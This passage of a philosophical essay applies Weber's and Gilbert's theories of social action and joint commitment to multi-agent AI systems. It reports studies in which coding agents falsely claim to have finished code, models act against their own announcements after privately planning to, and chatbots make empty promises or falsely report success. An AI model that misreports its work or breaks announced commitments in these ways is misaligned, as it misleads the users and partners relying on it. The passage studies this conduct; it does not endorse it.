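Other findings cast doubt on the percentages. Promotional language and similar signs of human involvement in the text were not associated with irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that the two capture different kinds of involvement, but one of them may not capture involvement at all. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study and found 99 of them irregular. Yet these agents were obviously automated, with typical gaps of under four minutes and, in one case, about a hundredth of a second,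 so irregular timing evidently doesn't require a person. The results don't directly contradict Li's, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and Li used only posts.

Zhang and colleagues inferred that people ran most agents interactively because activity peaked in North American and European business hours. But an agent on a laptop also stops when its owner shuts the lid, so the daily cycle is weak evidence of what happens while the agent is running. Their evidence of coordination is stronger. They found that 13.7% of agents shared numbered names, duplicate texts or closely matching hours with other agents. Agents under 136 different names posted the same instruction for creating a cryptocurrency token a total of 2,411 times.

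No study gives a trustworthy figure for the share of agent activity that people directed. Li, Ma and colleagues assume that the agents were autonomous and acknowledge that this may overstate their autonomy. Where a person dictated the message, Weber's remark about machines applies directly, because the person acted with others in view and used the agent as the means.

### Whether language models are social at all

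*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models in general are weak at social behaviour, though Moltbook could be an unusually poor place to look for it. In older research on multi-agent systems, an intelligent agent had to be reactive (it responds to its surroundings), proactive (it takes the initiative) and social (it can cooperate and compete with others). According to the paper, language models have the first two abilities but often lack the third. Developers train each model on its own to answer a user. When several models work together, they cooperate because of an orchestrator, a fixed workflow or a setup that feeds one model's output to the next. In some cases the result is an ensemble, a set of independent predictors whose answers somebody combines.

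La Malfa and colleagues also cite a survey in which 37% of breakdowns in such systems came from agents being misaligned or badly coordinated with one another. They also report that in one early framework, two models sometimes swapped roles by mistake or exchanged messages endlessly, and that models did badly on tests of working out what others believe and want. The evidence on this ability was already mixed, since Li, Ma and colleagues cite work that attributes something like it to language models. The tests on both sides predate the models of late 2026.

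Systems from 2026 address some of the complaints. La Malfa and colleagues found that only 22 of more than 1,400 papers dealt with agents acting at their own times instead of in a fixed sequence. Agents on Moltbook routinely act at their own times, each on its own machine. The reviewing agents in Anthropic's search for new enzymes were more than independent predictors, because each one's verdict depended on another agent's output. The complaint about orchestrators still applies to most managed teams, and Moltbook shows that removing the orchestrator is not enough to produce much social behaviour.

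The bigger difficulty is that La Malfa and colleagues set a higher standard than Weber. They want agents to learn in training how to reason about one another's goals, negotiate and win one another's help. Weber leaves open what makes people likely to take account of one another. A clerk who takes account of customers only because the manager insists still takes account of them. So an orchestrator's instructions can be the basis of a social relationship, provided each agent's output depends on what the other does.

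### The team, the panel and the network

In a managed team, this dependence holds between the lead agent and each subagent. The subagent works from the lead's brief. The lead writes the brief by considering what the subagent is likely to do with it, and may write a different one after reading the results. If we count running instances as agents and read "meaning" functionally, that is a social relationship. The subagents usually have no such relationship with one another. In the team that compares how several countries license nuclear reactors, the subagent researching Canada would write the same report if no other subagent were researching France. This changes if subagents read one another's notes or review one another's work. A lead that calls on a subagent for one answer and never adjusts to it is closer to using a tool, and Weber doesn't count action as social when it takes account only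 of inanimate objects. On the borrowed reading, the team contains no social relationship, because the user is the only person involved.

The voting panel in its basic form fails Weber's test. Five agents read the same insurance claim and vote without seeing one another's answers, so each responds only to the claim, just as Weber's pedestrians respond only to the rain when they open their umbrellas. Combining the votes afterwards doesn't change how the agents cast them. The panel would begin to pass if members could see earlier votes and change their own, or if knowing that four others were voting changed how an agent judged the claim. An engineer could test the second case by telling only some of the agents about the other voters. Failing Weber's test doesn't rule the panel out as a group agent, because the test wasn't designed to identify group agents.

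An open network can pass Weber's test more clearly than either. When the household's agent and the repair firm's agent haggle, each responds to the other's last offer and anticipates the next, so they pass even though their interests conflict. Even on the borrowed reading, the householder and the firm have a social relationship. But sharing a platform doesn't guarantee one. On Moltbook, the pairs of agents that kept returning to each other plausibly had social relationships, to the extent that their owners weren't writing the messages. Most pairs did not, and the agents that pasted templates under every post weren't even acting socially.

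## Gilbert's account of the plural subject

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that social science needs a concept that separates groups from crowds, and that Weber's idea of social action doesn't supply it. Drivers at a crossroads meet Weber's definition, but nobody would call them a group. Gilbert looks for that concept in a very small case, two people out for a walk, and argues that families and guilds have the same basic structure.

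### What Weber leaves out

In her doctoral thesis, *On social facts* (1978), Gilbert argued that social action is a poor guide to what the social sciences study. Her best-known example is suicide. Many people who kill themselves aren't protesting or sending a message to anyone, so on Weber's definition their acts are not social. Gilbert finds it absurd to exclude suicide from social science for that reason.

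In *Review of Margaret Gilbert, Social Facts*, Rosen (1989) suggests Weber could reply that even a solitary suicide is social in a sense, because people form their intentions in a language they share with others. But almost everything anyone does deliberately is social in that sense, and Gilbert had already dismissed such senses in her thesis as too weak to mark out a social science.

Gilbert's other complaint, which matters more for the study of groups, is that Weber leaves out the most important concept in the field, that of a group. Urbanski (2014), in *L’influence de la théorie du sujet pluriel de Margaret Gilbert*, recalls her example of mushroom pickers in a wood who take care not to get in one another's way, and even let their neighbours onto "their" patch. They are acting socially in Weber's sense, but they don't form a group. Weber could accept this, since he never said that social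 relations turn people into a group. Gilbert may also overstate the importance of groups. Little (1993), in *Gilbert on social facts*, points out that social scientists can explain how a new transport system changes where people settle without mentioning groups in Gilbert's sense.

### Jack and Sue go for a walk

In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) asks what we would have to add to a solitary walk to make it a walk with someone else. In her example, Sue Jones is walking alone on Horsebarn Road when a man in a black cloak starts walking about a foot away from her. Being close together isn't enough to make this a walk together. The man's closeness may even disturb Sue because they are not walking together.

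Suppose Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith, whom she would like to get to know, and Jack feels the same about her. Each wants to keep walking beside the other. But Sue looks worried, so Jack suspects she would rather be alone. Jack is famously reclusive, so Sue suspects he hopes she will turn back. They have matching goals without knowing it, and Gilbert concludes that they are still not walking together.

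The goals might then become common knowledge, perhaps because the two have walked along for several minutes without any sign of discomfort. Gilbert argues that this is still not enough for Jack and Sue to be out on a walk together, though many people would say it is. On a real walk together, if Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead, Sue might call out "Jack!" with some impatience, or catch up and tell him to slow down. This is a mild rebuke, and both of them would understand that she is entitled to make it. Jack has a matching obligation to notice the gap and do something about it, though he can choose whether to wait, slow down or ask if she is tired. For Gilbert, an analysis of walking together is incomplete if people could meet its conditions and still deny that they have these obligations and entitlements.

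Common knowledge of each other's goals is not enough to pass the test. If Jack wants Sue's company, he would be foolish to leave her behind, and she might well think him inconsiderate. But she could badly want to call out to him and still feel she had no right to, because nothing has happened between them that gives her a say in how fast he walks.

Telling each other their goals doesn't make Jack and Sue walk together either. Jack says, "My goal right now is to go on walking in your company", and Sue says the same to him. Gilbert asks us to imagine that they take each other strictly at face value, like members of a society of Literalists. Each can add that they plan to call out if the other drifts ahead. Jack may then expect Sue to call, but only as he might expect rain from a dark sky. If she keeps quiet and he complains, he has to argue that she should have realised he might rely on her.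 If they were really walking together, he could simply demand to know why she hadn't alerted him.

A much more ordinary exchange is enough. Jack coughs, asks Sue whether she is Sue Jones and whether she would mind if he joined her, and she says that it would be nice. Both the announcements and this exchange make it public that each would like the other's company. But the announcements only describe two people's separate goals, while in the exchange each shows a willingness to accept the goal jointly with the other.

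Small children seem to notice something similar. Urbanski describes an experiment by Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello with children aged two to four. In one condition, an adult invited the child to play a game together and the child accepted. In the other, the adult joined in while the child was playing. In both, the adult then stopped without warning. Most children who had accepted an invitation tried to bring the adult back, for example by pointing at the game, while the others generally played on alone. Two-year-olds showed no significant difference between the conditions, which suggests that this understanding develops at around three. As Urbanski says, the experiment can't show whether the children felt wronged or had merely expected the adult to stay, since a small child is unlikely to rebuke an adult stranger.

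### How a joint commitment binds people

Gilbert calls what Jack and Sue create a joint commitment. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she introduces the idea by comparing it with a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly sets off in the other direction, and is annoyed with herself when she notices. She has made a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because she had decided to go there and hadn't changed her mind. A decision therefore commits the person who makes it, but that person can cancel it at any time.

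People make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and it is common knowledge that all have done so. For example, when Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes, both become committed. Bob was not committed before she answered. People don't always need an explicit agreement to make a joint commitment. Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) gives an example in which Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working on the details.

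Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that the obligations in an ordinary agreement begin at the same moment and that neither can survive without the other. A pair of promises lacks this structure. For example, Mike and Jane might agree that Mike will walk their dog Fido at three and Jane will feed him at five. If they were exchanging promises, Mike would have an obligation as soon as he spoke, while Jane was still free. If Mike then failed to walk the dog, Jane's promise would still stand, because only Jane can break it. But if they have an agreement and Mike breaks it, it no longer requires anything of Jane, though she may still have to feed Fido because he is hungry.

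Gilbert compares a joint commitment to a string that two people hold taut between them, which neither could do alone, and to a lock that needs a key from every party. If Jack gets bored with the walk, he remains committed unless Sue also agrees to stop. The parties can make other arrangements, such as letting one of them decide for both. Jack can walk off anyway, but that breaks the commitment and gives Sue grounds for complaint that she would not have had if they had agreed to stop.

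### What a group can believe when its members don't

The parties to a joint commitment undertake to do something "as a body", such as pursuing a goal or holding a belief. Gilbert explains this as speaking and acting so that together they imitate a single person who has that goal or belief. Suppose Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. At least when talking with Joe, Betty must not look amazed if he says he is about to prove an important theorem, though she doesn't have to believe personally that he is brilliant. Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed in any such way a plural subject.

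Jack and Sue can become the plural subject of a belief during their walk. Jack remarks on the terrific weather and Sue agrees. When their friend Jill comes along complaining of the heat, Sue can say, "We think it's great." They can also acquire a rule. If Jack keeps letting Sue choose the path, and apologises when she teases him for taking over, they have jointly accepted that she decides.

A group's belief can differ from what most of its members think. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Public emotions and collective responsibilities*, an article on Gilbert's recent work, gives the example of a six-member committee choosing a candidate for a post. Two members vote for Mario Rossi, one votes against and three are undecided and abstain. The committee's rules require only a majority of the votes cast, so its position is that Rossi is the best candidate, although only two members believe it. A member can say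 without contradiction that the committee considers Rossi the best but that she has doubts. Conversely, everyone in a reading group may privately admire a poem, but the group has no view of it until somebody praises it and the others agree.

Gilbert says the same about intentions. Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, recount her example of Ned and Olive, who agree to walk to the top of a hill. Partway up, each privately loses the intention to reach the top. Gilbert holds that they still intend, as a pair, to get there, since they haven't called the plan off together. This is much harder to accept than the committee's opinion of Rossi, because the committee took a vote, while Ned and Olive have only an arrangement that both would be glad to drop.

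In *Walking Together*, Gilbert goes further and claims that all social groups are plural subjects, and vice versa. She accepts that the blue-collar workers of a country are often not a plural subject, and concludes that they need not be a group. She also doubts that the population of the United States is a clear case of a group.

### Why these obligations are of their own kind

When Sue rebukes Jack for walking too fast, she does more than tell him what would be good for him. If Jack wants her company, he has a prudential reason to slow down, but that reason depends on what he wants. Gilbert borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between being obliged to do something and having an obligation to do it. A person can be obliged to act simply to get what he wants, and his failure to do so doesn't in itself entitle anyone else to rebuke him.

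Gilbert also doesn't think that the obligation is moral in the usual sense. It seems that people with no concept of moral duty could go for a walk together and still expect each other to keep up. Jack might also know that he and his companion both want to walk side by side, yet not judge that he has any moral duty to make this happen.

In her 1993 paper, Gilbert adds that an obligation of joint commitment lasts as long as the commitment does, even when there are excellent reasons to violate it, whereas other obligations can end when circumstances change. In her example, Sally is out walking when a child falls and breaks an arm, and she has an obligation to help immediately. A minute later, an elderly person nearby has a heart attack. Gilbert thinks that Sally's obligation to help the child immediately has disappeared, so she violates nothing by running to the other patient. But if Sally had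 agreed to go to a party and missed it to save a life, she would have broken an agreement, even though she did the right thing.

Gilbert draws a similar line between having the standing to rebuke someone and being justified in doing so. If Jack has just had terrible news, it might be cruel of Sue to complain about his pace, although she would still be entitled to. Gilbert is inclined not to call these obligations "moral", but in 1993 she left the question open, and it may be largely a matter of labels. Her theory depends more on the claim that the obligations come from the joint commitment itself, not from any good that keeping it would do.

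### Acting together without obligations

Kopec and Miller argue that people can share an intention without a joint commitment. In their example, a shop manager stops two strangers and offers each a gift certificate if together they can bring the ingredients for an ice cream sundae to a checkout within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the shop, and a buzzer starts the countdown before the strangers can talk. Each runs to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. They have clearly acted together, so they shared an intention. But Kopec and Miller think that if one of them had wandered off to do her shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, since she had never agreed to take part.

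They expect Gilbert to insist that a rebuke would be justified, and suggest that anyone who agrees with her is thinking of the money. If the prize were only the manager's congratulations over the loudspeaker, the feeling that the stranger owed the other shopper help should fade. Gilbert could also reply that the shoppers may commit themselves when they look back at each other, since she allows Jake and Kirsten to do so with little more than pleased glances. But if a glance in the middle of a sprint is enough, it is hard to find any case of acting together that could count against her account.

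Another example is meant to show that people can have a joint commitment without sharing an intention. A wartime government recruits volunteers to build a bridge, all of whom are conscientious objectors. Each publicly agrees to do their part but secretly plans to sabotage the work. They lose equipment and spoil the concrete, and the bridge is never finished. Kopec and Miller find it obvious that the volunteers don't share an intention to build the bridge, although by Gilbert's rules they seem to be jointly committed to building it.

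Gilbert could answer that the volunteers were never ready to commit themselves. Kopec and Miller therefore change the story so that the volunteers are sincere at first and turn against the war later. The joint commitment is then genuine, and by the reasoning Gilbert applies to Ned and Olive, the volunteers still intend as a group to build the bridge. Gilbert can accept this without contradicting herself, but then we can infer from a shared intention what the volunteers owe one another and very little about what they will do. Anyone who wants to explain behaviour by shared intentions therefore has a reason to prefer an account that ties shared intentions to personal ones, as Bratman's does.

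Much of this dispute depends on whose intuitions are right. The paper *intuitions about joint commitment* reports a study that presented controlled scenarios to people with no training in the subject. Their answers gave weak evidence of some link between commitment and joint action, but no evidence that joint action requires commitment.

### Whether the account assumes what it explains

People have to communicate to make a joint commitment. In *Against Atomic Individualism in Plural Subject Theory*, Williams argues that they can communicate only because they already belong to a society. He imagines trying to get a man from an unfamiliar tribe to help him move a sofa. He might succeed with enough gestures, because both of them grew up among other people. A man who had never met another human being might not understand that someone shouting and waving about a tiger behind him was trying to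 tell him anything. If every society is a plural subject, and only people who have already lived in a society can form a plural subject, Gilbert's account is circular.

In her 1989 book, Gilbert offers two possible solutions, both of which Williams quotes. The first is that people might be born with the concept of a plural subject, and the second is that someone who had always been alone could still have a language. Williams replies that Gilbert asserts the first without arguing for it, and that if it were true, human beings would be social by nature, so it would be odd to begin a theory with isolated individuals. Against the second, he cites Genie, a girl discovered at 13 without language, whose ability to learn one was severely impaired. Evidence about real children doesn't refute Gilbert's claim, which was about what is conceivable, but Williams also doubts that we can imagine the mental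 life of someone who had always been alone.

Rosen had raised a similar worry in 1989. Once people can recognise certain behaviour as making a commitment and see that commitments have a force beyond prudence, it isn't surprising that they form groups. Explaining how they acquired those abilities is harder.

Gilbert said in 1993 that people who make an agreement need only the power to commit themselves jointly and need not be "asocial" in any other way. This supports her description of Jack and Sue, who grew up among other people and speak the same language, but gives less support to the claim that all social groups are plural subjects. Williams suggests giving up that claim and treating plural subjects as something people form within a society they never chose to join. Gilbert would then lose a general theory of society but keep her account of walks and committees.

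### Agreements at gunpoint

Many philosophers hold that an agreement made under threat isn't binding, or isn't an agreement at all. They reason that a genuine agreement creates a moral obligation to keep it and a forced one doesn't, so a forced agreement isn't genuine. Gilbert replies that they confuse two kinds of obligation. A threat may well remove any moral obligation to keep the agreement, but it doesn't remove the obligation that comes with the joint commitment.

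In Gilbert's example, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Ben understands what he is agreeing to and decides to agree because the alternative is worse. The father also has reason to want Ben's agreement, since Ben may later feel bound by it once the gun is gone. That doesn't mean Ben should go through with the wedding. If an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house, she may even have a moral duty to break the agreement as soon as he leaves the room.

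Gilbert's view that a coerced agreement can still create a joint commitment is consistent, but it has an awkward result. She says that a robber who demands your money at gunpoint has no standing to demand it, but that the parties to a joint commitment have the standing to demand that the others keep to it. It seems to follow that the robber can acquire this standing by first forcing you to agree to hand the money over. Gilbert can reply that the robber would never be justified in using it, but many people will feel that he doesn't have it at all.

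In a review of Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz explains that, for Gilbert, to be a member of a political society is to have an obligation to support its institutions. On her view, subjects of a dictatorship can have this obligation, though they may also have overwhelming reasons to rebel. Few of them could have it if coercion cancelled joint commitments.

### Whether a plural subject is an agent

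Gilbert's talk of a "plural will" makes a plural subject sound like an agent in its own right, and Rosen and Little both read her 1989 book that way. In 2015, Gilbert was more cautious. She defined a plural subject as just two or more people who are jointly committed in some way, and said she didn't mean that their commitment creates a new centre of consciousness.

List's conditions for agency cover beliefs, goals and action but not consciousness, so a group could be an agent without being conscious. Jack and Sue have jointly accepted a goal and a view of the weather. If a flood blocks their path, each is obliged to help keep the walk going, so they may have some of the flexibility that Pettit expects of an agent.

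Members of a plural subject may not do what they are obliged to do. Little objects that whatever a group does results from its members' choices, and that members often put their private interests first or leave the work to others. On Gilbert's account, the volunteers who turned against the war remain a plural subject with the goal of building a bridge, yet anyone who expected them to act like an agent with that goal would be wrong every day. A joint commitment is therefore not enough to make a group agent. It isn't necessary either if Pettit is right that a bee colony can be an agent, since bees make no commitments.

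A plural subject is better understood as people who are bound to one another, whether or not they behave as one agent. A committee that has rules for reaching decisions, and usually acts on them, has a much stronger claim to be an agent than Jack and Sue do. It can also outlast its members. Gilbert cites the sociologist Georg Simmel's observation that a group of three or more can survive the loss of any one person, whereas a pair cannot.

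## Whether AI agents can make a joint commitment

Jack and Sue commit themselves to a walk with a cough, a question and a friendly answer. AI agents exchange messages like these constantly. Gilbert's account suggests five things to check before concluding that such messages jointly commit them:

1. Each party has a will that a decision can bind.
2. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others.
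3. It is common knowledge that all have done so.
4. No party can end the commitment without the others' agreement.
5. Each party has the standing to demand that the others do their part.

### A promise about five lines of code

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of coding agents to add two features to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested the result. In one exchange, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before the rest of a function, and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on the report, but the check was missing after the merge. To make this a clear agreement, suppose the partner had replied, "Agreed. I'll leave those lines to you and do the rest."

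The first agent's promise stays in its context, where it can affect what the agent writes next, much as a decision affects what a person does next, though the effect can be weak. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put AI assistants into scripted office chats in which the assistant had promised a colleague something, such as booking a room for Alice once an agenda was final. When the colleague cancelled, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, still carried out the promise in 69% of runs. It would write that it understood, then act a few turns later as if nothing had changed. The researchers then gave the model a ledger in which to record its promises and their status, and showed it the ledger after every message. The share of promises it carried out after the colleague or her delegate had cancelled them fell from 67% to 6%. Engineers can therefore build a lasting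 record that guides later action, but whether this amounts to a will is a further question.

Readiness is easier to find. An agent that writes "I'll add the check" could only be announcing a plan, as in Gilbert's society of Literalists, but one that replies "Agreed" accepts a division of the work. Khatua and colleagues saw agents confirm their roles to each other in this way when they divided them successfully. A sceptic may say that the model writes "Agreed" only because its training favours cooperative replies. Gilbert can't object to the cause alone, since she thinks Ben commits himself even when he agrees at gunpoint. But Ben understands what he is agreeing to, so the sceptic's real doubt is again about the will.

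The software puts each message into the recipient's next prompt. If both agents know this, each can work out that the other has received the agreement, which comes fairly close to common knowledge. But an agent can receive a message and not use it. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% of them to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing. Broken commitments accounted for 32% and poor communication for the other 26%. The models dated from 2025, so current ones may do better. However, *AECP* (2026), a paper on communication between coding agents, still cites the same three causes. A shared board on which each agent had to restate the agreement would give better evidence that both had taken it in.

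People break joint commitments too, so the missing check doesn't prove that there was no commitment. It matters more whether the agent could treat the agreement as over without its partner's consent. In the office chats, a larger model, gpt-6.1-sol, dropped its promise in 83% of runs when an uninvolved colleague told it to. Once its instructions stated that only the person who made the request, or someone she named, could cancel it, the model almost always checked with her first. Without this rule, the five models that kept ledgers still recorded an unauthorised cancellation as valid in 42 to 85% of runs. These promises were to people, and the researchers had written them in advance, so agents might treat promises to one another differently.

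The partner could complain, "You said you'd add the check." The first agent might well apologise and add it, as Jack slows down when Sue calls out. But if it would do the same for anyone who asked, it isn't recognising the partner's standing to complain. A researcher could test this by sending the same complaint from the partner and from an unrelated agent, and comparing the responses. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with cancelled promises. When a bystander said to go ahead after all, five of the six models did so in at least 67% of the runs where no rule was stated. In the coding task, the partner couldn't tell that it had grounds for complaint until the merge. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste in parts of their code so that partners can check their claims.

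### Debtors and creditors

Computer scientists modelled commitments between programs long before language models existed. Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that social commitments hold groups together and that no organisation is possible without them. In Munindar Singh's model, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a content and often a condition. For example, a repair firm's agent (the debtor) might owe a household's agent (the creditor) a visit on Thursday (the content) if the household pays a deposit by Tuesday (the condition).

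The firm's agent creates the commitment by making the offer. The household's agent can release the firm from it, and so can whatever body sets the rules for their dealings, such as the platform. The firm's agent can also cancel it on its own, though the rules may then require it to pay compensation. Anyone with a record of the messages can work out who owes what without knowing how either program works inside, which suits agents that belong to different owners.

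However, Singh's commitments are closer to promises than to Gilbert's joint commitments, because the creditor can release the debtor alone. Adding a second commitment in the opposite direction would only create a pair of promises like Mike and Jane's, in which one can outlast the other unless a programmer has linked them. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) is even further from Gilbert, because it treats a promise as a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody, and a contract as an agreement made of many promises between pairs. Gilbert's Literalists could exchange any number of promises of this kind without being on a walk together.

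Software can also enforce a deal. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models play a board game in which players often needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, a player could agree to supply chips for its partner's moves and later refuse. In another, a judge model turned the negotiation into a contract, which took effect only if both players accepted it. The game then transferred the chips automatically. The researchers found that contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

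Both players must accept the contract, which resembles Gilbert's lock with a key for every party. But once the contract is in force, the program moves the chips whether or not the players regard themselves as bound. As with a vending machine, delivery doesn't depend on anyone having the standing to rebuke anyone.

### Three friends and a party

Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, offer a logic that represents the commitments of whole groups. They draw them as shapes called simplices. A point stands for one person's commitments, a line for a joint commitment between two people, and a filled triangle for one among three. In their example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. These are five of their six versions:

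| What the friends do | Shape | Who is jointly committed |
|---|---|---|
| Baldo says yes and Carla says no | A filled triangle | All three, to Carla staying away and the others being there |
| Baldo says yes and Carla doesn't reply | A line between Alex and Baldo | Alex and Baldo only |
| Each pair agrees privately that both will be there | Three lines around an empty triangle | Each pair, but not the three together |
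| Baldo and Carla will each come only if the other does | Two triangles that share Alex's point | All three, either to everyone being there or to Alex being there alone |
| Carla says yes and Baldo will let them know | Two triangles that share the line between Alex and Carla | Alex and Carla, whatever Baldo decides |

The second row distinguishes silence from refusal. If Carla says no, the others can plan on her absence and she can't expect them to keep a place for her, whereas if she says nothing, she has no commitment to them either way. The third row could easily arise among AI agents that agree on their work through private messages. Each of three coding agents might have an agreement with each of the other two without all three sharing a commitment.

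In this logic, D_G p means "group G is jointly committed to p". A configuration is one way the plans could turn out. D_G p is true in a configuration exactly when every member of G is present in it and p is true in every configuration that contains the same points for those members. In the last row, Baldo comes to the party in one configuration and stays away in the other. Both contain the line between Alex and Carla, and both have them at the party, so Alex and Carla are jointly committed to being there.

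In the configuration where Baldo comes, all three friends are jointly committed to his coming under the logic, although he has only said that he will let them know. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana interpret this as a commitment to both options, one in each configuration. It seems more natural to say, with Gilbert, that Baldo hasn't yet expressed readiness to commit to either.

A bigger limitation is that the logic assumes people are faithful to their commitments. In it, if a group is jointly committed to p, then p is true. So the logic can't describe a coding agent that is committed to adding a check but leaves it out. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana leave unfaithful agents to future work.

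Cignarale and Rincon Galeana do allow commitments to change. The friends restate their commitments, and any they don't restate disappear. In an example called "ghosting", Baldo has been part of the plans but stops answering the group chat, and the new diagram contains only the line between Alex and Carla. They say that Baldo has violated his earlier commitment, but the new diagram doesn't record this. For Gilbert, if Baldo really had committed himself, he would still be committed after he went silent, and the others could complain when he failed to turn up.

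A formal commitment can therefore record who the parties are, what they have agreed, and whether a whole group or only pairs within it have agreed. But it leaves out whatever makes the parties answerable to one another. For example, a database could list debts between programs even if the list had no effect on how the programs behaved.

### Whether models do what they announce

Several experiments test whether language models keep their word when breaking it might benefit them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they and the other players had announced in a game, then let them choose a move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the researchers, not the models, had chosen the announcements, so departing from them is weak evidence of unreliability. The researchers also tested one model at a time, against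 a description of the other players.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models make their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents planned privately, announced their moves in turn and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never acted against its announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any agent made, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody had to volunteer to give up some reward or all would lose. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% depending on the game. Where models acted against their announcements most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would.

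Some broken announcements helped the other agents. When five Llama agents shared a restaurant bill, they nearly always announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had ordered what they announced.

The variation between games suggests that a model's announcement often affects its choice less than the payoffs do. That is some evidence against joint commitment, which should give each party a reason to perform even when backing out would bring a higher payoff. But the rules made the announcements non-binding, and no agent accepted another's announcement, so on Gilbert's account the agents had no joint commitment to break. A better experiment would keep the payoffs the same and compare announcements with agreements, in which one agent proposes a plan and the others accept it. If agreement made no difference to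 what the agents did, it would be hard to argue that they had jointly committed themselves.

Shi and colleagues also mixed models from different companies. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted all ten rounds. This disagreement threatens common knowledge as well as trust, because agents can't commonly know that all of them have expressed readiness if they disagree about which words express it.

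### Whether sampling rules out commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't commit themselves to anything. His main topic is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires the ability to make commitments. That ability in turn requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker, and a capacity to regard actions as one's own. A thermometer that shows 22°C has neither. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position. A model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then samples one, often with some randomness. He argues that a random pick is not a decision, and that generating several lines of reasoning before picking one only repeats the process.

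Keshet is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a choice, but it doesn't prevent choice either. An operator can switch off the randomness so that the model always produces the most probable word, and this seems to make no difference to whether the model can commit itself. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing a model produces means anything to the model. Keshet supports this claim partly by saying that models trained on text connect words only with other words. That is less convincing for a coding agent, which runs its program and changes the code when a test fails.

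Keshet also denies that models respond to reasons. In the office chats, one model dropped 64% of promises without authorisation, but only 37% after a sentence was added saying that a promise belongs to the person you made it to. This looks like responding to a reason, but Keshet could reply that the sentence only changed the probabilities, without the model recognising it as a reason. Further behavioural evidence seems unlikely to settle the matter. The objection fails if a will requires only the beliefs, goals and actions in List's definition of an agent. If a will also requires that things mean something to the agent in Keshet's sense, the objection stands even with a better ledger.

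### Owners, and sessions that end

Another objection is that any obligation belongs to the people behind the agents. Keshet says that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This is plausible for the boiler repair. If the two agents agree on a Thursday visit, the firm owes the visit and the householder can complain, just as a solicitor's signature can bind a client.

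But obligations can exist at two levels. A shop can owe its customers service on Saturday while two of its clerks are bound by their own agreement about who will work that day. Similarly, owners' obligations don't rule out obligations between their AI agents, though the example doesn't show that agents have any. If only owners can be bound, as the objection claims, then coding agents that share an owner don't even involve a joint commitment between owners, because a joint commitment needs at least two parties.

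A third objection is that an agent loses its memory when the session ends. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" although nothing will make them run again before the user writes. The researchers gave 293 requests for follow-up to models that had no suitable tools and no information about when they would run. Four small open models made an empty promise or falsely reported success in 45.9% of their responses, and a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. When given tools such as a scheduler or a memory store, every model still sometimes made promises without using them.

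These were promises to users, but the same problem would affect promises between agents. It is less serious when the work fits into one session, as it did for the coding agents. Forgetting a commitment doesn't cancel it. If Jack forgets he agreed to walk with Sue, he is still committed, because he is still the same person. Whether that is true of an AI agent depends on what we count as the agent. If it is a single running instance, nobody is left to keep the promise when the run ends. If it is the instance together with its stored memory, a later run that reads the ledger can be the same party, though an agent that has to act overnight also needs a scheduler.

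### Agents that say "we"

Gilbert thinks people use "we" in a special way when they form a plural subject, as Sue does when she tells Jill, "We think it's great." Agents on Moltbook also say "we". In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied posts from 15 days in April and May 2026 to see when agents wrote about themselves as a group. They counted an identity claim as "strong" if it referred to AI agents as a group and did at least two of three other things: claimed that agents share a situation, contrasted them with others such as humans or AI companies, or said what agents are owed or threatened by.

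Of the 1,362 posts in the main analysis, 78 made a strong claim. Only 26 of 227 authors wrote any, and two authors wrote 44% of them. Legal and political events seemed to prompt such claims, which appeared in 11.9% of posts about those events and 3.0% of posts that weren't about outside events. However, a single author wrote almost half of the legal and political posts. The counts are also uncertain, because a second AI model that checked 50 posts the first had marked as strong claims gave the same label to only 19.

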